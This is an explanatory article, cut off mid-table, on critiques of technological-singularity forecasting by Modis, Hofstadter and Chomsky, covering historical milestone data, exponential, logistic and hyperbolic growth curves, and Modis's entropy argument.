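# Critiques of singularity forecasting by Modis, Hofstadter and Chomsky, and the replies to them

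## What the singularity is and what the three critics object to

The technological singularity is a predicted time when technological change becomes so fast and deep that people living before it cannot foresee life after it. In most forecasts, machine intelligence causes it by taking over research and design, so that progress no longer runs at human speed. The American inventor Ray Kurzweil, its best-known forecaster, expects it in 2045. Theodore Modis, Douglas Hofstadter and Noam Chomsky have all objected, in different ways, that such forecasts rely on speculation where they should rely on science.

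The word "singularity" comes from mathematics. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) explains that it marks the point at which a function breaks down, usually because its value goes to infinity. The mathematician John von Neumann applied the word to history in the 1950s. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) quotes a colleague's memory of von Neumann talking about progress that seemed to approach "some essential singularity in the history of the race". Vinge adds that von Neumann apparently meant ordinary technical progress, not superhuman minds. Later writers have used the word to mean at least three different things.

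### What Good, Vinge and Kurzweil meant

I. J. Good, a British mathematician and former Bletchley Park codebreaker, described the intelligence explosion in 1965. In a passage that Vinge reproduces, Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, at all intellectual activities. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can, including its own successors, and human intelligence would fall far behind. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), Good guessed that the first one would contain vast artificial neural circuitry. He declined to guess how later ones would work, since ultraintelligent machines would design them.

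The explosion doesn't follow from those premises alone. If each improvement is harder to find than the last, the process can fizzle out. Later writers have described what else is needed, without referring to a historical growth curve. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007), an AI theorist who defends Good's idea, used a comparison to nuclear fission to explain that each improvement has to trigger, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size. The philosopher David Chalmers, cited in Muehlhauser (2012), said that people have to build the first machine by an "extendible method", one that is easy to improve and yields more intelligent systems when improved. More recently, Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* distinguished feedback through software, chip technology and chip production, and allowed that software might be enough by itself.

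Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University and a science fiction novelist, shifted the emphasis to what people can know. He told a NASA-sponsored symposium in March 1993 that greater-than-human intelligence would arrive through computers, networks, links between brains and machines, or biology, and that at this point "our models must be discarded". Yudkowsky explains the reasoning with the chess computer Deep Blue. To know where it would move, you would have to play chess as well as it did. Vinge considered superhuman intelligence essential to the singularity, and without it he foresaw only a glut of technical riches. If the singularity failed to happen, he said, hardware performance would level off in the early 2000s because nobody could automate the design work, and people would enjoy a golden age that was also the end of progress.

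Kurzweil's singularity is the far end of a trend of accelerating progress. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) argued that evolution, biological or technological, uses the methods produced at one stage to create the next, so the rate of progress grows exponentially. As a technology becomes more cost-effective, it attracts more resources, and the growth rate itself rises. When one approach, such as shrinking transistors, exhausts its potential, another takes over. His main example is computer speed per dollar, which he plotted for 49 machines across the twentieth century. He found that it doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years until 1966, and every year by the time he wrote.

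He then turned to progress as a whole and estimated that its rate doubles every decade. This is the basis for his claim that the twenty-first century will bring 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000. The total is 20,460 if each decade counts at the rate it reaches at its end, with ten years at double speed, ten at four times, and so on up to 1,024 times. A smooth doubling gives about 14,800, which doesn't change the general picture. The larger difficulty is that "overall progress", unlike speed per dollar, has no agreed measure, and much of the quarrel with Modis is about what could serve as one.

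In a magazine article, Kurzweil (2006) called the singularity a future period in which change is so fast and far-reaching that it irreversibly alters human existence. His 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near* added dates. *Machines of Loving Grace* quotes his expectation that by 2029 an AI will "do everything that any human being can do", and that by 2045 people will have multiplied their intelligence a billionfold by merging with machines. He kept both dates in his 2024 book *The Singularity Is Nearer*, where they appear on the second page, according to Sarosiek's (2025) review, *Ray Kurzweil’s manifesto of technological utopia*.

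Kurzweil, Good and Vinge mean different things by the singularity, so evidence against one can leave another unaffected. If the growth of computing power flattened tomorrow, that would be strong evidence against Kurzweil's law, but Good's argument would still hold if somebody had already built one machine that was skilled enough at design. If machines reached human level in 2029 and no runaway improvement had followed by 2035, that would be consistent with Kurzweil's timetable, which puts sixteen years between human-level machines and the singularity. It would be hard to reconcile with Vinge's view, since he expected superhuman machines shortly after human-level ones and a post-human era perhaps a month or two after that.

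Yudkowsky goes further and argues that the strong versions contradict each other. He says that extending today's trend in chips to 2099, past the arrival of smarter-than-human machines, contradicts Vinge's claim that nobody can predict what such minds will do. It also contradicts Good's runaway, in which machines would push progress off the old curve. Kurzweil does disagree with Vinge, because he thinks people can already make meaningful statements about life after the singularity. Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998) also debated with Vinge, on an email list, whether humans could understand their posthuman successors.

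Vinge based his dates largely on the steady improvement of hardware, so a break in that trend would count against his timing but not against his definition.

### Exponential, logistic and hyperbolic growth

Exponential growth adds a constant percentage per unit of time. Logistic growth, the S-curve, has a ceiling. Modis (2012), in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, states that its rate is proportional both to the amount already achieved and to the amount remaining, so growth is slow at the start, fastest in the middle and slow again near the ceiling. In hyperbolic growth, the percentage rate is proportional to the quantity's size, so a quantity ten times as large grows at ten times the percentage rate.

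All three curves in the table start at 1. The exponential doubles every ten years, the logistic curve initially grows almost as fast but has a ceiling of 100, and the hyperbola initially grows at only 1% a year.

| Year (t) | Exponential: 2^(t/10) | Logistic: 100 / (1 + 99 × 2^(−t/10)) | Hyperbolic: 100 / (100 − t) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 20 | 4 | 3.9 | 1.25 |
| 50 | 32 | 24.4 | 2 |
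| 90 | 512 | 83.8 | 10 |
| 99 | 955 | 90.6 | 100 |
| 99.9 | 1,017 | 91.1 | 1,000 |
| 99.99 | 1,023 | 91.2 | 10,000 |
| 100 | 1,024 | 91.2 | no value (division by zero) |

At year 20 the exponential and logistic curves differ by about 3%, which is less than the error in most historical data. The hyperbola stays below both for ninety years, then rises far above them in the last few weeks. Only the hyperbola has a mathematical singularity, because its first doubling takes 50 years, the next 25, the next 12.5, and infinitely many such doublings fit into a century. The exponential takes ten years for every doubling, so its value is always finite.

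Kurzweil acknowledges this in his 2001 essay. He explains the mathematical term as a constant divided by a number approaching zero, which is the hyperbolic formula, and then concedes that the growth rates he predicts "remain finite". Even his "double" exponential growth, in which the growth rate also grows exponentially, has a finite value on every date. He predicts growth that looks infinite to an unenhanced human being. To get the year 2045, he therefore has to choose a level of machine power that he thinks is enough and read the date off his curve, whereas the hyperbola's formula itself determines year 100.

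The computer scientist Ed Felten made the mathematical objection in *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, a post for CITP, a technology policy centre at Princeton. A literal singularity needs a doubling time that shrinks to zero, and he knew of no theoretical reason to expect one. He added that virtually nothing in nature or society grows faster than exponentially. Paul Christiano disputed this in a comment, saying that human population growth had risen from 0.001% a year to 0.01%, then 0.1%, then 1%. He agreed that growth rates cannot keep rising for ever, but thought most people would call it a singularity if they rose very much further. Christiano seems to be more accurate about the history, but this doesn't refute Felten's point about infinity. If past data fit a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date, the pattern has to break before that date.

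### Modis, Hofstadter and Chomsky

Modis, a physicist who became a forecaster and founded the consulting firm Growth Dynamics, came to the subject as something of a believer. In the mid-1990s he thought he had been the first to discover accelerating change. He then found that others already had a following around the idea, but kept away from them because he thought they sounded unscientific. (The BBC programme *Horizon* later found his own publications on it "too speculative".) In 2005 the journal *Technological Forecasting and Social Change* asked him and four other members of its editorial board to review Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near*. In *The Singularity Myth*, Modis granted that the book was among the most serious publications on the subject but still called it "para-science". He argues that Kurzweil and his followers neglect natural laws, define terms loosely, don't verify their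 data and give no uncertainties. He objects to the historical milestones that Kurzweil plots and also to the curves. In *There Will Be No Singularity*, Modis (2011) holds that every exponential in a real growth process is a piece of some S-curve. He limits his conclusion to the kind of singularity in Kurzweil's book, and to the twenty-first century.

Hofstadter is a cognitive scientist who won a Pulitzer Prize for *Gödel, Escher, Bach*. He and his doctoral students build what L3D Wiki (2007) describes as computer models of perception and analogy in small, carefully chosen domains, so he knew from his own work how limited such programs were. He gave his views in interviews in 2007, the year his book *I Am a Strange Loop* came out. *An Interview with Douglas R. Hofstadter, following ''I am a Strange Loop''* (Cohen, 2008) is one of them. He complained that writers like Kurzweil blend good ideas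 with bad ones until a reader can no longer separate them. This is an objection to how they argue, and some of their conclusions could still be true. He also disliked the vision itself, and Rough Type's *Hofstadter on AI* quotes him calling it "a deeply pessimistic view of the nature of the human mind". He said he was glad that AI still had a very long way to go, but in 2023 he changed his mind about how far away it was.

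Chomsky is the linguist whose work did much to end behaviourism's hold on the study of language. His criticism comes from an interview, *Noam Chomsky on AI* (Danaylov, 2013), published on a website devoted to the singularity. The show notes on Digital Podcast quote him as arguing that a program is a theory written in a notation that a machine can execute, and that it should be judged like any other theory, by whether it gives insight. He thinks existing programs don't, and that a theory of being smart is "eons away". He was also tired of the promises, and Truthdig's *Noam Chomsky Is Sick of Hearing About the Robot Takeover (Video)* quotes him telling an interviewer that he had been hearing them for 60 years. Good had accepted part of Chomsky's premise in 1965, when he wrote that designing an ultraintelligent machine would require a better understanding of the brain, or of thought, or both,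 but he expected that understanding to come within decades.

An answer to one of these three objections may not answer the others. More careful curve-fitting could satisfy Modis but would not persuade Chomsky. A machine that outperformed people at most intellectual work, with no theory of intelligence behind it, would seriously challenge the view that engineers need the theory first, but it would not resolve Modis's doubts about the data. Hofstadter would have less to object to if forecasters marked which of their claims were established and which were guesses, even if the guesses were poor.

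Some people close to the subject also worried about rigour. In *About the Volume*, a note on the 2012 academic collection *Singularity Hypotheses*, the editors wrote that many speculative forecasts had cast doubt on the field, and they asked contributors to restate the idea of a singularity as a conjecture that evidence could refute.

### Four questions to keep apart

Restating it that way means splitting it up, because "will there be a singularity?" runs together at least four questions.

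- Has technological change accelerated in the past? Kurzweil says it has, and Modis largely agrees with him, writing of an exponential pattern of change up to now. They differ over how well the data show it.
- Will the acceleration continue? Kurzweil thinks so. Modis expects the rate of change to start falling soon. The same past is compatible with both, as year 20 in the table illustrates.
- Can machines exceed human intelligence? Good and Vinge build on a yes, and Chomsky sees no theory from which anyone could build such a machine. This could happen in a world of slow growth, or fail to happen in a world of fast growth.
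- Can anyone put a date on it? Good thought an ultraintelligent machine more likely than not before the year 2000. Vinge, aware that enthusiasts had been promising thinking machines for thirty years, wanted to avoid a forecast that is always thirty years off, and said he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. A person can accept that such machines are possible and still think that nobody has a method for dating them.

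## Evidence from lists of historical milestones

Modis and Kurzweil both tried to determine whether technological change has accelerated by using lists of history's turning points, from the Big Bang to the Internet. They found that the time between successive turning points has shrunk from billions of years to decades. They used the same data, which Modis had collected, but disagreed about what comes next.

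### How Modis built the data set

For an article in 2002, Modis gathered fifteen lists of turning points, which together contained 302 events. His sources included the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, a timeline from the American Museum of Natural History, the astronomer Carl Sagan's "Cosmic Calendar", and a list from Paul Boyer, a biochemist and Nobel laureate. Modis sorted the events by date into a histogram and looked for clusters, where several lists named an event at about the same time. He found 28 clusters and called them canonical milestones. He dated each milestone by averaging the dates in its cluster, counted back from the year 2000, and added an error bar to show their spread. Averaging shifts some events, such as the asteroid impact that killed the dinosaurs, which ends up 55 million years ago, about 11 million years too late.

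Modis openly acknowledges weaknesses in the lists. In 2012 he wrote that only twelve of the fifteen were independent, although he counts thirteen elsewhere in the same chapter. Boyer's list had no dates, so Modis supplied them, and another list consisted of his own guesses. He admits that the twelve lists he already had heavily biased those dates and guesses. One source was an assignment that a biology professor had posted online for a class. Only Sagan's list covered the whole period with dates, and most of the others came from specialists who focused on their own fields.

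Kurzweil had already plotted a selection of his own events, which left him open to the charge of choosing them to fit. For *The Singularity Is Near* he therefore also plotted the fifteen lists, and then the canonical milestones without the Big Bang. Modis describes the result as a central graph from which Kurzweil launches his whole argument. Both axes are logarithmic, with an event's age on the horizontal axis and the time until the next event on the vertical axis. The points fall close to a straight line. On the canonical list, the first multicellular life appeared a billion years ago and the next milestone came 570 million years later, whereas modern physics is a hundred years old and the next milestone came after fifty years.

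Modis (2025), in *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence*, later rebuilt the data set for human history alone. He reduced 128 events to fourteen milestones, from the domestication of fire to AI. He kept three of the old lists: Sagan's, Boyer's, and one that he had drawn up with the neuroscientist Eric Schwartz. He added 25 events from ChatGPT, which he checked and edited. He also emailed more than a hundred Nobel laureates in the sciences. Two laureates and two other scientists looked at the list and suggested one or two additions each. The new data set seems weaker than the original collection, because Modis helped produce most of it and ChatGPT, which learned its history from other people's writing, is hardly an independent source.

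The dates are also less certain than they look on the graphs. In the older data, *Homo sapiens* appeared 555,000 years ago and people tamed fire 325,000 years ago. In the newer data, fire comes first, at 700,000 years, and *Homo sapiens* follows at 300,000. Changes this far back hardly affect the fitted curves, but the histogram may exaggerate the trend. Modis used bins that get wider further back in time, since no fixed width could suit both the Stone Age and the twentieth century. Two events a thousand years apart can therefore merge into one milestone if they happened 100,000 years ago, while recent events forty years apart stay separate. This choice causes some of the shrinking of the gaps. Modis repeated the 2025 analysis with only the 56 events that appear at least twice in his data and got much the same result, but he again used widening bins.

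### From gaps to a measure of change

Modis wanted a number for how much each milestone changed the world. He reasoned that a milestone is more important if it brings more change, or if its effects last longer before the next upheaval, and defined:

importance = change × time until the next milestone

He then assumed that all canonical milestones are equally important, because he had selected them as the most important of all. If importance is the same number for each, change equals that number divided by the gap. Setting it to 1 gives change = 1 ÷ gap. Modis (2026), in *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity*, gives dates from which anyone can do the sum:

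| Milestone | Approximate year | Years to the next | Change (1 ÷ years) | Years to the next on Modis's fitted curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Renaissance, printing press, scientific method | 1513 | 287 | 0.0035 | 318 |
| Industrial Revolution | 1800 | 103 | 0.0097 | 149 |
| Modern physics, electricity, cars, aeroplanes | 1903 | 46 | 0.0217 | 74 |
| Nuclear energy, DNA, transistor | 1949 | 46 | 0.0217 | 42 |
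| Internet, genome sequencing | 1995 | 28 | 0.0357 | 29 |
| AI, big data, social media | 2023 | not yet known | not yet known | 27 |

Each value for change in the fourth column is the reciprocal of a gap between milestones and doesn't come from studying the events themselves. "Milestones come faster" and "each milestone brings more change" are therefore the same statement here, and the results depend heavily on the assumption that all milestones are equally important. If the Internet and the genome were only half as important as nuclear energy, DNA and the transistor, their change would be 0.018 instead of 0.036. That is less than the 0.022 of the milestone before, so the peak would already have passed. The results also depend on how events are grouped. Nuclear energy, the transistor and the structure of DNA arrived within about a decade of one another, and counting them separately would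 give gaps of a few years and far higher values for change.

Modis fitted a bell-shaped curve to the values for change. It is the slope of the logistic S-curve, so it peaks at that curve's midpoint. He plotted it against the milestone's number in the sequence, not against calendar years, because the milestones crowd together too much in recent times for an ordinary time axis. The formula for milestone number x is:

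change = Mα ÷ [(1 + e^(−α(x − x₀))) × (1 + e^(α(x − x₀)))]

Modis's fit gives M = 0.1849, α = 0.8119 and a midpoint x₀ of 13.71. AI is milestone 14, 0.29 past the midpoint, and multiplying that distance by α gives 0.235. The change is then 0.150 / (1.79 × 2.27) ≈ 0.037, which corresponds to a gap of 27 years, from 2023 to 2050. He expects a cluster of advances around then, probably in bioengineering, neuroscience, nanotechnology and quantum computing.

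He reports an R² of 0.98 for the fit (1 would be perfect) and writes that the curve aligns closely with all the data points. The curve fits the last two gaps well, but it gives 74 years for modern physics, where his table has 46.

A more serious difficulty is that the peak lies beyond the data. Modis could calculate a change for only thirteen milestones, since the fourteenth has no successor yet, and his fitted curve peaks at milestone 13.71. The last of these thirteen values is the largest, and no gap between milestones, from fire to AI, is longer than the one before it. The acceleration does weaken in the data. Starting with the gap after the Renaissance, successive gaps were 31%, 36%, 45%, 100% and 61% as long as the one before. This is some evidence for Modis, but it comes from five numbers, and several of them would change if he moved a date by ten years. If he dated AI to 2013 instead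 of 2023, the Internet's change would be 0.056, which is one and a half times as high as the peak of his fitted curve.

The decline Modis forecasts will also be slow to appear. He expects the gap between AI and the next milestone to be slightly shorter than the gap between the Internet and AI. The first gap he expects to be longer than the one before it runs from 2050 to 2085. He has also moved the peak later, from the mid-1990s in his earlier fit, at the last milestone then on the list, to a point between the Internet and AI in the newer one, around 2015 by interpolation.

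### The forecasts for 2009 and 2033

In 2012 Modis fitted both a bell curve and an exponential to the 28 milestones in his older data set. He found that they described the past about equally well, with the bell curve slightly ahead, but their forecasts differed. The bell curve put the next milestone in 2033 and the one after it in 2078. The exponential, whose forecast dates have already passed, put the next one in 2009, followed by others in 2015, 2018, 2020 and 2021, with infinite change soon after 2022.

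*Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity* (Modis, 2024; first published in 2022) compares the exponential forecast with what happened. Five milestones should have arrived by then, but Modis saw none as important as the Internet, DNA or nuclear energy. This is strong evidence against the exponential forecast, but weaker evidence against Kurzweil, who did not make that forecast and rejects the method behind it.

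By 2025 Modis had decided that AI was a milestone and that it had arrived in 2023. Counting from 1995, his bell curve had predicted a wait of 38 years, until 2033, and the exponential a wait of 14 years, until 2009. The bell curve was somewhat closer, missing by ten years rather than fourteen, but Modis was judging his own forecast. He writes that he had anticipated AI by 2033, which makes the earlier prediction sound more specific than it was. In 2022 he had suggested that advances in AI, robotics, nanotechnology and bioengineering might together make up the 2033 milestone, perhaps with a human mission to Mars.

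His rule is to date a milestone from when society began to feel its impact. That's reasonable for ChatGPT-era AI, but milestone 14 also includes big data and social media, whose impact people felt well before 2023.

### Could fading memory produce the same line?

The earliest of these complaints about Kurzweil's milestones was that he might have chosen them to fit his curve. In *Postscript Re: Ray Kurzweil* (2000), Jaron Lanier, a pioneer of virtual reality, asked whether Kurzweil was "stacking the deck". Lanier wrote that a pessimist could list Sputnik, Apollo, the space shuttle and the failed Mars missions of the time to make space exploration appear to be winding down. He also recalled that in the 1960s, the American Revolution, the Civil War, votes for women, civil rights and the anti-war movement could have been arranged as an accelerating curve of moral progress that pointed to a singularity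 around 1969.

In *One Half of an Argument*, Kurzweil (2001) answered that the trends become clearer with more data points. As evidence, he said that nobody could name a calculating device from 1901 that gives better value than those of 2001. This is a good answer for computers, whose price and speed are on record, but it doesn't help with a list that runs from the Cambrian explosion to the Web. He also argued that the steps have become shorter, since the main animal body plans took tens of millions of years to appear and the Web took only a few years. This argument depends less on which events people remember, but someone must still decide that the two are steps of the same kind.

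The fifteen lists in Kurzweil's 2005 book are a better reply to Lanier because no single person picked the events. But all the compilers lived at about the same time, and Modis saw that this could make recent events seem more important. In "An Afterthought" at the end of his 2012 chapter, he described a woman who had told him that Facebook belonged on the list because it was as important as the Internet. He asked whether Edison would have agreed, or whether people a thousand years from now would. Fewer events stand out the further back we look, and he thought that this alone would be enough to explain the pattern of his milestones. He later said that he got the passage into the book "despite the vehement objections of the editor".

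A short calculation bears him out. Suppose that there has been no acceleration at all, and that important events have always happened at the same rate. Suppose too that an event's chance of making it onto a list is inversely proportional to its age. The number of listed events per year at age T is then k ÷ T, where k is a constant, and the typical gap between them is T ÷ k. If k is 2, the gap is half the age:

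- 500,000 years for events a million years old
- 5,000 years for events 10,000 years old
- 50 years for events a century old

Taking logarithms gives log(gap) = log(age) − log 2, which is a straight line with a slope of 1 on a log-log plot, just like Kurzweil's. The equation doesn't include the calendar date, so a scholar with the same sort of memory who counted back from 1800 or 1200 would draw the same line and see history accelerating towards his own time.

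Modis's 2026 table fits well with the idea that we forget older events. For the eleven milestones from fire to modern physics, the gap to the next one is always between 44% and 75% of the milestone's age in the year 2000. A straight line through those eleven points on a log-log plot has a slope of 1.03 and an R² of about 0.998. Real acceleration towards a date near our own would look much the same, so the fit can't distinguish between the two explanations. Older lists might help. Modis's table has nothing between the Renaissance and the Industrial Revolution, a gap of 287 years. If history books written around 1800 also include no great turning point in that period, this would support real acceleration. If they describe many world-changing events from the 1600s and 1700s that we have since dropped, forgetting explains at least part of the pattern.

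In 2025 Modis answered his own objection, writing that people are unlikely to forget a handful of supremely important events and that his fit depends mainly on the last six milestones, which cover only about 500 years. People surely won't forget the printing press, but memory also affects how finely we divide the past. Electricity and nuclear energy are separate milestones today, and a historian in the year 5000 might well group both under "industrialisation", just as Modis's own table groups the first cities with the invention of agriculture.

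### What happens when the line continues to the present

Kevin Drum, a political blogger who accepted most of Kurzweil's case for thinking machines, described a different problem with the milestone chart in Washington Monthly's *The Singularity*. The version he used stopped about thirty years before the present. When he extended the line to the previous month, he found that "paradigm-busting inventions" should be arriving about a week apart, which they were not. His figure is about what we should expect if the gap between milestones is roughly half their age, since an invention one month old would then have a successor within two weeks.

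The technology writer Kevin Kelly discussed Drum's chart in *The Singularity Is Always Near*, published in The Technium. He argued that any such graph puts the singularity at "now", whenever now is, and that Benjamin Franklin would have seen it coming in 1800. He called the singularity a mirage that travels with us. Kelly partly confuses two kinds of growth. An exponential makes a straight line when only the vertical axis is logarithmic, and it has no special date. The milestone chart's line is straight with both axes logarithmic and time measured back from the present, and for that kind of chart his point about "now" is correct. But Franklin's line would have run right up to 1800 only if he had listed events that were recent for him and that we leave out because memory of them has faded.

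Kurzweil gave both critics the same reply. In *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*, Kurzweil (2006) called the extension "utterly invalid". He argued that a straight line can be a guide to the future only if the time axis is linear and someone has checked that the technology won't run into a limit. The milestone graphs, he said, are meant only to show past acceleration. For forecasting, he referred readers to another chart in his book, which has a linear time axis and shows how quickly people adopted inventions from the telephone to the mobile phone.

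He is right that a log-log plot like this can't show the future, because age zero lies infinitely far along the axis. But Drum had extended the line only to the previous month, which can be plotted. The reply doesn't explain why a pattern that held for billions of years should fail in the last thirty years. It also narrows the claim. If the milestone chart is evidence only of past acceleration, it doesn't support 2045 or any other date, and it is still open to the objection that memory produced the line.

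### The hyperbola of Panov and Korotayev

Another group of researchers thinks that the milestones do point to a date, and that Kurzweil picked the wrong curve. Korotayev (2018), in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, re-analysed the list that Kurzweil had taken from Modis. Andrey Korotayev, who works in Moscow on the mathematics of long-run history, followed the physicist Alexander Panov in turning the data upside down. In place of the years to the next milestone, he plotted milestones per year. The best fit was a hyperbola:

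milestones per year = 2.054 ÷ (2029 − year)

The function fitted to Kurzweil's milestone data has an R² of 0.999 and a singularity in 2029. Korotayev finds it odd that Kurzweil printed a graph of this function a few pages after the milestone chart, to explain what a mathematical singularity is, but never noticed that it matched his data.

The number 2.054 means that each gap between milestones is about half as long as the one before. With exact halving, a present gap of 20 years is followed by gaps of 10, 5, 2.5 and so on, and the whole series adds up to 40 years. Each gap is always half of the time remaining, so the rate is 2 divided by the time remaining. Modis's "exponential" forecast has the same structure. Growth by a constant factor per milestone is hyperbolic growth in calendar years, which is why his forecast reached infinity shortly after 2022.

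Korotayev's main argument is that two independently compiled lists, Modis's and Panov's, fit nearly the same hyperbola. Panov compiled his in Moscow without knowing of Modis's, using thirty works, eighteen of them Russian, none of which were among Modis's sources. His 20 turning points hardly match Modis's for long stretches of prehistory, yet they fit a hyperbola with a constant of 1.886, a singularity in 2027 and an R² of 0.999. Korotayev says that he took neither man's calculations seriously until he saw the similarity between the two curves.

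The agreement between Panov and Modis makes it unlikely that the pattern comes from one person's taste. It does little to answer the objection about memory, because both were looking back from the first years of this century, and two people who forget at the same rate will agree. The very high R² is weak evidence for the 2029 date, since the 2026 table gives almost the same R² with 2000 instead. Moving the singularity by 25 years changes the time between a milestone and the singularity by less than 1% for every milestone older than agriculture, so a few recent points determine the date. Panov had got 2004 by applying a different technique to his own list.

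The formula has also begun to fail as a forecast. It predicts that the next milestone after the Internet in 1995 would come about 17 years later, in 2012, but Modis dates that milestone, AI, to 2023. It then predicts another milestone as great as AI less than three years after 2023.

Korotayev doesn't believe the trend will reach infinity. He reads the singular date as a sign that the trend is about to reverse, and his model is world population. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues showed that population since the year 1 had followed a hyperbola that would become infinite on 13 November 2026. From the early 1970s, half a century before that date, growth fell away from the curve and began to look logistic. The population record is probably the best evidence in the milestone debate that something accelerated, since demographers' estimates don't depend on which inventions people remember.

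Modis also uses population. He found that its yearly increase peaked in 1997, about 25 years before his curve of change peaks, which is roughly the time a newborn takes to grow up and start contributing. He grants that this doesn't prove causation. He is also comparing a measured decline in population growth with a decline in change that exists only in his extrapolation. He cites the economist Robin Hanson's claim that a falling population means less innovation, but changes it to say that a falling growth rate is enough. That is a much stronger claim, because a population can keep growing for decades after its growth rate has peaked.

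### Modis's argument from entropy

Modis takes his reason for choosing a curve that comes down again from physics, because the milestones alone don't justify that choice. Entropy is a measure of disorder, or more precisely of how many ways a system's parts can be arranged, and it doesn't fall in a closed system. Complexity, in the sense Modis starts from, is how hard the system is to describe.

Modis's main illustration, taken from the physicist Sean Carroll, is a cup of coffee with cream. At first the cream lies on top, and the cup is orderly and easy to describe. At the end the coffee and cream have mixed completely, and the cup is disorderly but again easy to describe. In between, the cream forms swirls that would take pages to describe. So entropy rises throughout, while complexity rises and then falls. Modis concludes that complexity behaves like the rate of change of entropy, so if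 entropy follows an S-curve, complexity follows a bell curve.

He illustrates the same idea with a die that people throw for centuries. As its corners wear down, it can come to rest on a rounded corner as well as on its six faces, so the outcome is harder to predict. Eventually it becomes a sphere and lands the same way every time. We can put numbers on this:

- six equally likely results carry 2.58 bits of information per throw
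- seven carry 2.81 bits
- a sphere with one result carries none

The information per throw rises by at most 9% before dropping to zero. By comparison, Modis's measure of change grew about 14,000-fold between fire and the Internet.

The die also raises a question about Modis's definitions. He defines entropy as information content and says that the sphere has the most, although throwing it tells you nothing. This makes sense if he means the total information from all the throws so far, which grows until new throws stop adding to it. But then complexity is the rate of change of entropy by definition, just as speed is the rate of change of distance. In 2026 Modis accepted that the relationship stems from the definitions he chose and doesn't hold rigorously in every case. He notes that it would imply that a system at rest has no complexity.

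A law about closed systems may also not apply to society. Human civilisation takes in sunlight, food and fuel and gives off heat, and as long as energy keeps flowing through it, the second law of thermodynamics doesn't require its internal entropy to approach a maximum. Modis himself described the world of the 28 milestones as "a non-equilibrium open system". He cites work by the physicist W. T. Grandy to the effect that the rate of change of entropy governs events in such systems. Even if that's right, it doesn't mean that the rate must rise and then fall. In 2026 Modis asserted that entropy typically follows an S-curve in both closed and non-equilibrium systems, but he didn't derive this.

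Even if Modis is right about the bell curve, the physics doesn't determine when the peak comes. He points out that the solar system is about halfway through its life and so near its own peak. But the sun has some five billion years of fuel left, and "about halfway" is too imprecise on that scale to distinguish this century from one a million years away, so his date comes entirely from the thirteen gaps.

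His measure also can't detect the decline in complexity he predicts. He introduces 1 ÷ gap as the *increase* in complexity that a milestone brings. The gap between two dates is always positive, so total complexity can only go up. If the increases follow a bell curve, the total follows an S-curve and levels off at a ceiling. In 2012 Modis said more carefully that the *rate* of change would soon decline. In the later papers he says that complexity itself will decline, and he speculates that people will probably do less well when it does. But his own figures have complexity still rising after 2050, in smaller steps and at longer intervals.

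## Evidence from growth curves

Modis also has an argument against the singularity that doesn't depend on milestones. He says that exponential growth in any real process is the early part of an S-curve, and that when the growth begins to seem explosive, the ceiling is usually only about ten times higher. Kurzweil agrees that there are ceilings, so the two disagree mainly about how high they are. He thinks the one for computing is trillions of times above today's level.

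### Why Modis expects a ceiling

The logistic law comes from biology. Rabbits in a fenced field multiply in proportion to their number until the grass runs short. The same equation describes epidemics, rumours and sales of a new product, which spread quickly until few people are left to reach. In *The Singularity Myth* (2006), Modis wrote that nothing in nature follows a pure exponential, and that even an explosion is better described from beginning to end by a logistic curve. He accused Kurzweil of criticising people who extend straight lines on ordinary graph paper and then doing the same on logarithmic paper.

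The law doesn't apply to everything that grows. Modis (2007), in *Strengths and weaknesses of S-curves*, says that a forecaster needs a well-defined "species" that can multiply and competes for a limited resource. Failing that, the data should already cover a large section of an S-curve. Computing power per dollar doesn't clearly meet either condition, because it's a ratio rather than a population and Kurzweil's data for it show no slowdown in growth.

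Modis also objected to Kurzweil's "double" exponential for processor performance divided by cost, the measure Kurzweil prefers. Modis believes that performance follows an S-curve upwards and cost follows one downwards, and that a forecaster should estimate both curves before dividing. He is right that the result needn't be a double exponential, but his method still allows the ratio to keep growing exponentially. A cost that follows an S-curve down to zero falls by a nearly constant percentage a year in its late stages. If cost halves every few years, the ratio doubles every few years, even if performance has stopped improving. Only a minimum price, such as the cost of materials, would stop this growth.

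They also argued about the "knee", Kurzweil's word for the stage at which exponential growth begins to look explosive. Modis drew the same exponential at four different vertical scales, and the apparent knee moved from time 70 to time 7, because the curve itself has no special point. In his reply to Kelly, Kurzweil defended the knee as the stage at which growth begins to matter to people. When the Arpanet grew from 10,000 nodes to 80,000, only a few thousand scientists cared, but the same eightfold growth from 10 million nodes had far greater consequences. This answer is sensible, but it means that nobody can find the knee from the curve alone. Modis adopted this meaning for the sake of argument and tried to work out how far above the knee the ceiling must be.

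The general argument is still popular. Alexander (2026), in *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, complains about people who respond to any chart of AI progress by saying that all exponentials eventually become sigmoids (another name for S-curves). He grants that this is "technically true". But a curve that eventually flattens can still pass the level people worry about, so the critic also has to show that it will flatten before then.

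### The gap between the two curves

To find out when an S-curve visibly departs from an exponential, Modis compared a logistic curve with the exponential that it resembles in its early stages. If M is the ceiling, α the steepness and t₀ the midpoint, the S-curve is:

S-curve = M ÷ (1 + e^(−α(t − t₀)))

Long before the midpoint, the 1 in the denominator is negligible, and the formula becomes an exponential:

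exponential = M × e^(α(t − t₀))

Let p be the penetration, the share of its ceiling that the S-curve has reached. Rearranging the first formula gives e^(α(t − t₀)) = p ÷ (1 − p). When the S-curve is at M × p, the exponential is therefore at M × p ÷ (1 − p), which is 1 ÷ (1 − p) times as high. The excess, as a share of the S-curve's current value, is:

gap = 1 ÷ (1 − p) − 1 = p ÷ (1 − p)

At a penetration of 13%, the gap is 0.13 ÷ 0.87, or about 15%.

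| Penetration (p) | Gap as a share of the current value | Gap as a share of the ceiling | Ceiling ÷ current value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.0% | 0.01% | 100 |
| 5% | 5.3% | 0.3% | 20 |
| 10% | 11.1% | 1.1% | 10 |
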